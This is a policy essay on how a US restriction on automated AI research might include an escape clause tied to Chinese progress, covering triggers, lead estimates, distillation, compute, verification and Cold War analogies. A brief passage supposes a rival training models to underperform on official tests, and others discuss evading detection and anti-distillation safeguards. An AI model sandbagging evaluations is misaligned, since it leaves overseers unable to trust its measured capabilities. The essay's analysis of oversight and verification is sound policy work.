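A capability trigger depends on how the rival's best model performs on named tests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed such thresholds for American companies. He would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, and would have a qualified agency set the levels, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He does not specify the levels. An escape clause could apply the same thresholds to foreign models.

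If Congress chose the level that the best Chinese models have already reached, the trigger would fire at once. If it chose the level of the best American models on the day the restriction began, a rival seven months behind would reach it in about seven months at its present pace. The level that best fits a limit on automated AI research is a model that can build its successor without human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, no company has such a model yet, though he thinks one may come in the near future. But a rival's progress might accelerate sharply once it had such a model, so the finding could come too late to be useful.

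The choice of test matters as much as the level a rival must reach on it. Because AI research is mostly software work, a drafter might reasonably pick a test of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. Observers disagree about how China compares with the United States on this skill. According to Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, the American lead in coding agents is large and shows no sign of closing. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, agentic coding is where China is closest to the United States. A trigger set slightly below today's American level could be months away if ChinaTalk is right, and much further off if Gradient Flow is.

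A rival can avoid a capability trigger by keeping its best model internal or by training it to do badly on the official tests. Chinese labs tend to release their models quickly, according to evidence cited by ChinaTalk, but they have had no legal reason to hold them back. A domestic company that wanted the restriction lifted could help the rival reach the threshold by publishing its methods or doing little to stop foreign labs from copying its models. A statute with this trigger would also need to include a duty to protect models against copying.

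### The lead in months

A trigger based on the lead best matches what supporters of an escape clause fear, but it needs an agreed estimate of the gap. In an analysis published in late 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China was about 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work.

The smaller figure is based on work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk suggests that the real lead may be about two months longer, or nine months in total, because Epoch dates models by public release and American companies often keep their most capable models internal for months. The headline figure nevertheless remains 6 to 7 months. Because ChinaTalk builds on Epoch's number, the agreement between them does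 not independently confirm it.

The larger figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. It estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute (the processing power for training and running models) as the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. It estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months by training on the outputs of American models (distillation). Evidence for the distillation estimate is scarce. IFP calibrates it partly on distillation experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran with its R1 model, and ChinaTalk says that other estimates are close to IFP's but vary widely.

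Amodei's estimate is compatible with Epoch's. According to Freedom Bunker, he wrote in his November essay that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The gap looks much smaller when measured by scores. Hajdari cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March. Gradient Flow says the overall lead has changed hands more than once since early 2025. If a statute referred to "the lead" without naming a measure, an official could choose one that showed a nine-month lead or one that showed no lead.

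A single release can also change assessments of the lead. After the Chinese lab Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, Aqib Zakaria said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* (2026) that the United States had been pulling further ahead in the preceding months, but that now "everyone in the US AI community is a little bit afraid". A trigger that required the lead to stay below the limit for two or three quarters would be less sensitive to a single model, but slower to respond.

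American companies could shrink the measured lead without changing the true one. If officials compare public releases, a lab only has to hold its best model back for a few more months. Officials could count internal models instead, since they can demand access to domestic labs, but that would overstate the lead because they would be comparing everything the American labs have with only what the Chinese labs choose to show.

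### Why a rival's speed depends on the leader's

Drafting matters because it links the rival's progress to the leader's. ChinaTalk takes the word from professional cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind and saves energy. Distillation is one form of drafting, but there are others. A lab some months behind can adopt efficiency gains that others have proven, and can buy training datasets and practice environments for far less than the leader paid. It also benefits from careless talk and, in some cases, theft.

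Most of the public evidence concerns distillation. Anthropic reported in February that Chinese companies had run some 16 million exchanges with its models, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, which focused on agentic coding. In September Anthropic attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. China has dismissed such American claims as groundless, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Exchange counts don't show how much the resulting models improved. *America First*, an essay that argues the United States could slow down alone because Chinese labs depend on its models, admits that its evidence for this dependence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". It also credits Chinese labs with techniques that American labs have since adopted.

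If a rival gains as much from drafting behind the leader as ChinaTalk claims, slowing the leader will also slow the rival, because the rival will have less to learn from. The effect on the lead can be large. Suppose both countries have been progressing at the same speed, with the leader seven months ahead, and a restriction then cuts the leader's speed in half.

| Rival's speed after the restriction | Gap closed per month | How long the lead lasts |
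|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 months of progress | 7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 months |
| 70% | 0.2 months of progress | 7 ÷ 0.2 = 35 months |
| 50% | none | indefinitely |

These speeds are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how much a rival would slow. The slowdown would probably not start immediately, because the rival could keep learning from models the leader had already released. If the rival continued at full speed for the seven months it needed to reach the leader's position at the start of the restriction, then dropped to 70%, the lead would last 24.5 months.

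The usual measure of a lead would hide part of this change. A rival trails by seven months if the leader had a model like the rival's current one seven months ago. For the first seven months of the restriction, a rival at full speed reaches levels that the leader also reached at full speed, so the measured lead stays at seven months even though the true gap has halved by the end of that period. The measured lead then falls quickly, to three months in month 11 and zero in month 14. A clause with a three-month limit would be triggered only three months before the rival caught up.

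At 70% speed, the measurement would be even more misleading. Over the first ten months, the measured lead would rise from seven months to ten, while the gap in progress would fall from seven months to five. An administration could cite the rising measured lead as proof that the restriction was doing no harm. Officials would do better to track both countries on a common scale of test results and compare their levels.

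ChinaTalk separates two ways of slowing down. One limits what companies may use, such as compute or AI systems that automate research, and ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. The other lets research continue but delays public release. If drafting, or learning from released American models, moves China ahead by about six months, and American labs hold their models back for six months longer, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap may hardly change. A limit on automated AI research is of the first kind, so it would slow American labs directly, and any resulting slowdown in China from having less to learn from would come later.

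A serious objection is that Chinese labs use their compute more efficiently, and so depend less on American work than the estimates imply. A ChinaTalk article questions this, citing Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason why labs with less compute should find software improvements faster than labs with more. American labs can run more experiments, and Chinese innovations also spill over to them.

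American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI reports that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Resellers in China offer access through overseas proxies, and a coding model's actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, which would give the United States more room to slow down alone. But China would also lose less from an American slowdown, which would weaken the case that it would slow down too.

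### A stated rate of progress

A rate trigger limits how much the rival's models may improve in a given period. Drafters might prefer it because it doesn't require them to know how far ahead anyone is. China's lag has averaged seven months, which suggests that its models have been improving at roughly the American pace. If the limit were set at the American pace from before the restriction, China would be so close to it that small measurement errors would determine whether the restriction stayed in force. If the limit were set at the leader's slower pace under the restriction, a rival that carried on as before would exceed it at the first measurement.

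A limit that seems strict can still let a rival catch up. In the example above, a rival at 70% speed would never set off a trigger at 80%, but it would close the gap after 35 months. Whether a rate trigger protects the lead therefore depends on the size of the lead and the leader's own speed.

The length of the measurement period also matters. Suppose that a new Chinese model brings two months' worth of extra progress at once. Over three months, the rival has made five months of progress, or 167% of its normal rate. Over a year, it has made fourteen months of progress, or 117%. An official who wanted to find that the rival was continuing would measure just after such a release, while the rival could try to prevent that finding by spreading out its releases or splitting a large improvement into several small ones.

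### The compute advantage

How much of its lead a country loses by restricting AI depends on what each country can do with its chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, argues that America's main advantage is compute. He estimates this advantage at about nine to one, or a lead of several years, and thinks it matters more than a few months' lead in models. By "pacing" he means running frontier AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that labs spend on it, while companies continue to deploy AI. He takes the safety case for pacing as given and examines only whether the United States has enough of a lead to do it.

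The first part of the argument is that more compute lets a lab run more experiments in parallel and use more AI systems as researchers. The returns diminish, so Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, roughly the square root of its compute advantage. An American lab could use part of its lead to improve safety and then match Chinese research speed with a fraction of its chips. The second part concerns deployment. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 8.5 units of compute left to China's 0.5, enough for 17 times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

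Parrack also points out that speed has drawbacks. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not be much slower overall. A lead is also of little use if a foreign state can steal the model weights, the files that contain a trained model, so time spent on security protects the lead as well as the public.

Estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese compute vary because they count different things. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put it at ten to one and growing. IFP's estimate of sixteen to one covers only the top labs. Nine to one is a reasonable middle figure for the two countries, but the gap between individual labs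 is much wider.

That difference affects the estimate of drafting. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and sixteen times the compute gives a 13-month lead, then nine times gives about 10 months and 3.5 times about 6. An observed gap of seven months would then leave only about three months for drafting to explain with the nine-fold ratio for whole countries, and none with Parrack's 3.5-fold ratio for single labs. IFP's actual conversion may be more complicated, but the claim that China would be twice as far behind without American help clearly depends on which chips one counts.

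Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute while American companies could not, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the worry about pooling. It argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one lab, and that China already has enough to match training runs of about 100,000 processors. For example, if four American labs split nine units of compute equally and China pooled its one unit, each American lab would have only 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese lab. But CSIS expects a single frontier model to require millions of processors by 2030 if current trends continue, in which case pooling would help China less.

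Compute increasingly speeds up AI research because AI systems do more of the work. A domestic ban on this automation would remove much of the country's speed advantage, while a rival with fewer chips could still use them to automate research. A cap on research compute, which is Parrack's example, would not have this problem. His argument about deployment holds under either law, since a country that restricts research can still deploy its existing models.

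### Amodei's limit and the case for export controls

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He defines pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and says it does not mean halting training. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei holds that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, Amodei fears, those projects could pull ahead, take the safety risks that American companies were avoiding, and put China "in a position to militarily dominate democracies".

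On this view, a domestic restriction uses up the country's lead over its rivals. Amodei writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But if the lead is 6 to 12 months, it allows a delay of one year at most. A longer delay would require an agreement or slower progress by the rival.

His own proposal for automated AI research would use up the lead slowly. A much more capable new model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length and China did not slow down, a seven-month lead would cover two waits of 90 days or three of 60. The actual delay should be shorter, because people and older models would keep working during each wait.

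To enlarge the budget, Amodei wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling, remote access to data centres and the theft of model weights. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again combines cooperation with China on safety with "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three legislative proposals that the essay supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

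This suggests that a statute could require tighter export controls when the lead falls below the limit, and lift the restriction only if those controls failed. In the worked example, if the rival continues at full speed, the gap shrinks to three months of progress after eight months. Returning the leader to full speed would hold the gap there. Using export controls to slow the rival to half speed would also hold it, but neither country would then be developing at full speed.

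There is good evidence that chip limits hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Liang also said that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power to get the same results. Domestic chip supply may not fill the gap soon. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic policy paper cites a projection that Huawei's aggregate computing capacity will be only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

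Tighter export controls may not be available on demand. NDTV describes a truce under which Beijing keeps supplying rare earths in return for lower tariffs, and China could restrict those supplies again. American data centres also need Chinese components. Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and policing that would mean monitoring facilities in several countries. Trump has been open to selling China some advanced processors, such as Nvidia's H200, although Beijing has so far avoided them. Controls also act slowly, because the rival keeps the chips it already has. A clause that relied on them would have to set its limit early, perhaps at a six-month lead rather than a two-month one.

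Controls may also make a shared limit harder to reach. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei seeks to slow China down while admitting that pacing will eventually need Chinese cooperation. These aims do conflict, because a rival that expects tighter controls whatever it does has less reason to restrain itself. Controls that tighten if China continues and ease if it stops would answer part of the complaint. But Amodei wants a lead "as large as possible", which leaves little to offer in exchange. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also pointed out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy because it competes with Chinese open models.

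### Whether a lead in models decides national power

A trigger based on the lead makes sense only if losing the lead does serious harm. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead in model benchmarks and trail in robotics, manufacturing, energy or military use. A better model doesn't produce drones without factories, minerals and trained engineers. He argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other in a specific way, such as allowing a cyberattack that the other cannot detect or recover from.

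The dispute reflects two bets on how countries win at AI. JPMorganChase describes the American bet as frontier capability and the Chinese bet as adoption, with cheap, good-enough models spread through the economy and sold abroad. If the Chinese bet is right, a lead of months in model capability is a poor guide to power, and restricting frontier research harms the United States less than opponents of the restriction fear. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* reaches a similar conclusion from the American side. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones on benchmarks but argued that the larger American stock of chips would still give the United States an advantage in putting AI to use.

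Others doubt that any lead would last. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes the belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage and remain dominant. A very large lead may even be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough.

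The best reply to the sceptics is that a brief lead in automated AI research could compound until factories and minerals no longer offset it. Nobody has shown that this will happen, but people who want to restrict automated AI research usually do so because they think it might, so they cannot easily dismiss a rival's lead in it. The sceptics' point is stronger against a trigger based on general benchmarks. Bauschard's test would favour a trigger tied to a named capability, either automated research itself or something with a direct military use.

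### Which countries, companies and releases count

Adding countries to the list of rivals makes the restrictions more likely to be lifted, so there is a case for naming only China and any other state that could use a lead in AI to threaten the United States. An allied programme may be just as likely to cause an accident, but it gives Washington no competitive reason to resume research.

A clause that names a state must also define which companies belong to it. A test based only on location works badly when Chinese labs rent chips in Southeast Asia. Chhabra (2025), in Senate testimony for Anthropic, said that Anthropic refuses access to companies anywhere in the world if entities headquartered in restricted regions such as China own a majority of them. A statute could use the same ownership test to decide whose research counts as the rival's. A firm with a 49% Chinese stake could fall outside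 this test, so a drafter might add a test of who controls the research or receives its results.

The clause also needs a rule for foreign research that involves American companies. If any research on foreign soil counted, an American developer could move prohibited work to a subsidiary abroad and then cite it as evidence that foreigners were continuing. Excluding all work that American companies own, fund or supply with models would prevent this.

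Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and adapt, are common in China. Kumari cites a figure of 41% for Chinese models' share of downloads last year on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An open release is convenient evidence for officials because anyone can test the model. It shows what the developer could do at the time of release, and it should count towards the developer's country under a capability or lead trigger, but it doesn't show that the developer used AI to automate the research.

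Downloading a model should not count as continuing development. A third country that runs a Chinese model gains a capability without doing any of the research that the restriction covers, and American firms such as Airbnb have experimented with Chinese models too. The distinction matters most for American models. If the trigger were a rival's access to a model above a certain level, an American company could set it off by publishing such a model itself. Limiting the trigger to models that the rival has trained would prevent this when the rival uses the published model unchanged. But a Chinese developer might also improve an American model with further training, so the statute would have to say how much of the work must be the rival's own.

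## How a government would know, and how often it would be wrong

Whichever trigger Congress chose, an official would have to establish facts about a country that has not agreed to inspections. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that almost any sustained restraint implies international verification. An escape clause would operate without that verification, so the official would have to rely on evidence from data centres and their power supply, chip sales, published models, and intelligence about work inside the labs.

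### What outsiders can observe

Large AI data centres are hard to hide, mainly because they have to get rid of so much heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly enough to run chips with the combined computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Below that size, the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

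| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the limit holds only if nobody is hiding anything. If a state conceals its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. Monitoring the power grid would not necessarily expose such a site, because it could generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that 100,000 H100s need about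 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

Epoch AI estimates the power, computing capacity and cost of large data centres from satellite images and permits. But Epoch acknowledges that even a perfect analysis might not reveal who uses a site or how much they use it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

Chip records fill part of this gap because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

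Ownership records also miss rented chips. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand, according to the Institute for Progress. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Their applications should give American officials a better record of what computing power each Chinese lab rents.

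The same rule could make published models harder to interpret. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release, and one source told Reuters the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. If a Chinese lab released nothing for a year, an official could not tell from that alone whether it had stopped development, run short of chips or kept a better model to itself.

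A published model therefore shows only the minimum its developer can do, and even that minimum is uncertain. The Institute for Progress puts the Chinese lag at around eight months, while ChinaTalk puts it at six to seven. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

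### Why automated research is harder to see than the building

A data centre can serve customers, train a model and run research experiments on the same chips. From outside, an AI agent writing code for its own successor looks much like one writing code for a paying customer. A satellite image can show that China has built a large data centre, but not whether the chips are being used for work that an American law would prohibit.

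Much of the research also needs very little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers produced around half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Satellites reliably find only clusters more than a thousand times larger, and Scher knows of no method that could locate every cluster this small.

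Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a lab that wants to advance the frontier has to run bigger tests. This helps a government detect such work at a hidden laboratory with a few dozen chips, but it helps much less with a company like Alibaba, which could run the tests in a publicly known data centre.

Automation also removes people, who have often been the best source on secret weapons programmes. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence service to watch. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. A fully automated programme would worry supporters of the restriction most, and it could have the fewest employees who might defect or talk.

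When Anthropic called for a verifiable slowdown in June, it also warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (reported in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

Even with access to a lab, officials could still be unsure how much automation has accelerated its research. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's measurements suggest its recent models are on a faster trend, while Epoch's independent benchmarks showed no speed-up in AI capabilities as of August 2026. If experts cannot agree on the size of the effect at American companies, measuring it at Chinese ones would probably be harder.

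### What verification studies consider feasible now

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computation can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their plan involves installing special verification hardware in data centres and building a facility that both sides have checked, so it needs the rival's cooperation throughout. They think a government acting alone can use satellites and spying to learn the broad shape of another state's computing and power investments, but can't reliably learn what that state computes.

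The 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue can be divided in a similar way, by whether they need the rival's consent. The United States could act alone to set up secure channels for Chinese whistleblowers, offer asylum to their families, and gather intelligence on known labs or suspected secret ones. It would need China's consent for resident auditors, reviews of research code, or short-notice inspections. Scher also warns that some of the mechanisms are not ready for use.

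The methods that work without consent rely heavily on human sources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of using such sources as high, with less than a year of preparation. An agency could therefore start recruiting soon, but its recruits might not know what the government needs to learn. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that developers are getting better at spreading training across many small clusters. This makes hidden clusters harder to find by inspection, but whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could remain effective.

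The Institute for Progress says that no technical method for checking how a rival uses its chips is mature, and that barely 50 people worldwide work on such methods. It expects that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking if governments wanted a deal soon. It recommends that the agencies collect more intelligence on Chinese regulators, lab executives, research leads and chip companies. That suggests current coverage is inadequate, though outsiders cannot know what the agencies already have.

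For now, an official could show with some confidence that a Chinese company has a large data centre or that its published model passes a test. To show that the company has automated its research, the official would probably have to rely on a human source or an intercepted message.

### How often an alarm would be false

The following numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a rival says it has stopped automated AI research, and there is a 20% chance that it is secretly continuing. If it is, American intelligence raises an alarm 80% of the time. If it has really stopped, intelligence still raises an alarm 10% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

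| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is continuing | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Rival has stopped | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 alarms, 80 are false, or one in three. A 10% error rate produces this many false alarms because the rival has stopped in four times as many cases as it has continued. A clause that lifted the restriction after every alarm would therefore do so by mistake a third of the time.

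The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the initial estimate of how likely a violation is. If the chance of a violation were 5%, about 70% of alarms would be false, compared with 11% if the chance were 50%. China does not claim to have stopped developing AI, so a finding today that it is continuing AI development in general would almost certainly be correct. False alarms matter more if China later says it has stopped, or if the trigger is a specific activity that officials cannot observe directly.

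The assumed 80% detection rate may be too high. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) says that the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for about a 90% chance of detecting significant diversions of nuclear material, and its inspectors can enter declared facilities. If intelligence on AI development caught only half of all violations, 44% of alarms would be false (80 of every 180).

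A drafter could require a second source to confirm a violation before restrictions are lifted. If the second source has the same error rates as the first and is fully independent of it, both raise an alarm in 128 of the 200 real violations and in only 8 of the 800 other cases. The share of alarms that are false falls from one in three to about one in 17, but officials miss 72 violations instead of 40.

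Independent confirmation is difficult to get. Two agencies that read the same intercepted message are relying on one source. Suppose that half of the first source's false alarms have a cause, such as a planted document, that also misleads the second. Both sources would then raise a false alarm in 44 of the 800 cases, and about one in four confirmed alarms would still be wrong.

Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. An agency that reviewed a rival every quarter, with a 10% error rate each time, would have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring two independent sources to agree in the same quarter would reduce this to 4%, but would increase the average time to discover a real violation from 3.75 months to 4.7. If the agency still had to recruit the second source, the delay could be much longer.

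*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the ideal warning as one that is reliable and arrives before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Confirming a finding with a second source makes it more reliable but delays it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to judge that delay. In an illustrative model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted completely, because the follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the halt, so by month 24 the follower could catch up in 5.74 months.

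Waiting three months for confirmation would therefore use a quarter of the available time at first, and just over half of it after two years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that an American pause might gain only about six months in total, in which case the wait would use half the time from the start. A statute could save some of that time by letting companies prepare to resume after a single alarm, while keeping the restriction in force until a second source confirmed it.

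### The missile gap, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7, and in October it used the same rocket to launch Sputnik. American officials wanted to know how many missiles would follow. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and how quickly Soviet leaders might deploy them.

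The resulting forecasts, now declassified, were far too high. National Intelligence Estimate 11-5-58, from August 1958, predicted that the Soviet Union would have its first 10 ICBMs in 1959 and could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| August 1958, for 1961 or 1962 | 500 missiles |
| June 1961, for mid-1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961, for that month | 10 to 25 launchers |
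| Later histories, for 1961 | About 4 operational launchers |

Analysts corrected the estimate with a new kind of evidence, satellite photographs. The Corona satellites returned their first photographs in August 1960, and by the following summer they had covered enough of the Soviet Union for analysts to see that most of the expected missile sites did not exist. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in the 1960 presidential election, while President Eisenhower doubted it but did not want to reveal what the U-2 had photographed. Kennedy's administration later expanded its force to 1,000 Minuteman missiles, even though it knew by September 1961 that the gap favoured the United States.

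If a 1958 law had limited American missiles unless the Soviet Union was building a large force, officials would probably have used the August forecast to lift the limit. Making the release temporary would not have helped much. The specimen clause would have required officials to renew their finding about every six months, but they could have done so for three years using much the same evidence. A second agency might not have caught the mistake, because the agencies had the same limited photographic coverage. Army and Navy intelligence argued for lower numbers than the Air Force, but they had no photographs that could settle the argument.

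A drafter could guard against mistaking capacity for activity by requiring evidence of what a rival has done. An analyst who infers a secret research programme from the number of Chinese chips makes the same leap as one who inferred missiles from the number of Soviet factories. A rival's own statements are not much more reliable. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error about Soviet missiles by boasting that his factories turned them out like sausages.

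### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered plans for disposing of the American stockpile and limited further work to defence. National Security Decision Memorandum 35, which put this into effect, required the director of central intelligence to keep watching other countries' programmes, but it contained no clause under which the United States would resume its own if another country continued.

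The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union expanded its programme anyway. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the work behind legitimate research on vaccines and medicines. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) documents a system of military and civilian institutes that worked on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

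Western governments had some warnings. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. A study in *Science* by Matthew Meselson and colleagues matched the victims' locations to the wind from the facility, but it was not published until 1994. By 1984 the Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, but it did not know how large the programme was. That became clear after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

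While it was missing most of the real programme, the American government also made an accusation that was probably false. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the Soviet Union's allies were using toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. His evidence included samples of a substance called "yellow rain", which Meselson and other scientists later concluded were bee droppings.

Soviet officials made a similar mistake about the United States. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* that he believed the Americans had secretly kept their programme. He changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. A government with mistaken intelligence can thus invoke an escape clause over a violation that never happened.

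An escape clause in Nixon's 1969 order ending the US biological weapons programme would have done little to deter the Soviet programme, because Soviet leaders could expect to hide most of it. By the time the evidence was conclusive, the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades. The United States accused it of violations in 1984, and Russia admitted them in 1992. Yet the United States did not resume its own programme after either event, and it never withdrew from the convention, which let members leave over extraordinary events.

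American restraint survived because the reasons for it did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. Nixon had warned that biological weapons could have unpredictable and uncontrollable effects. His advisers also thought a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for them, and feared that an American programme would encourage poorer states to start their own. Supporters of a limit on automated AI research could make Nixon's argument almost unchanged, but the argument about military use is harder to transfer. Nuclear weapons protected the United States from the consequences of missing the Soviet violation, and it is unclear what would protect it if China secretly gained a decisive lead in AI.

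### Who gains from a finding

The Air Force produced the highest estimates of Soviet missiles and stood to receive much of the money for American ones. AI companies that wanted to resume restricted work would have a similar interest in a finding that rivals were continuing development, and they hold much of the evidence about Chinese labs. The Institute for Progress, for example, relies on an industry estimate of how much stopping distillation would add to the American lead, and a reviewer would want to see the data behind that estimate.

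Diplomats who want to protect talks with Beijing may resist a finding that China has continued development, and so may people who want to keep the restriction. Intelligence officials may favor one, since they are likely to be blamed more for missing a Chinese breakthrough than for predicting one that never comes.

Some errors have no financial motive. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that Americans keep describing China as catching up even though evaluations over the past year have consistently shown its models behind. She argues that they mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the whole industry. Worst-case planning can have the same effect. In 2025, Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said he assumed that China's best AI was "behind the curtain"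 and that "we should assume that at all times", according to The Washington Times. An official who adopted this assumption could never conclude that China had stopped, because they would expect to find no evidence of continued development even if it was happening. The assumption may still be sensible for a military planner.

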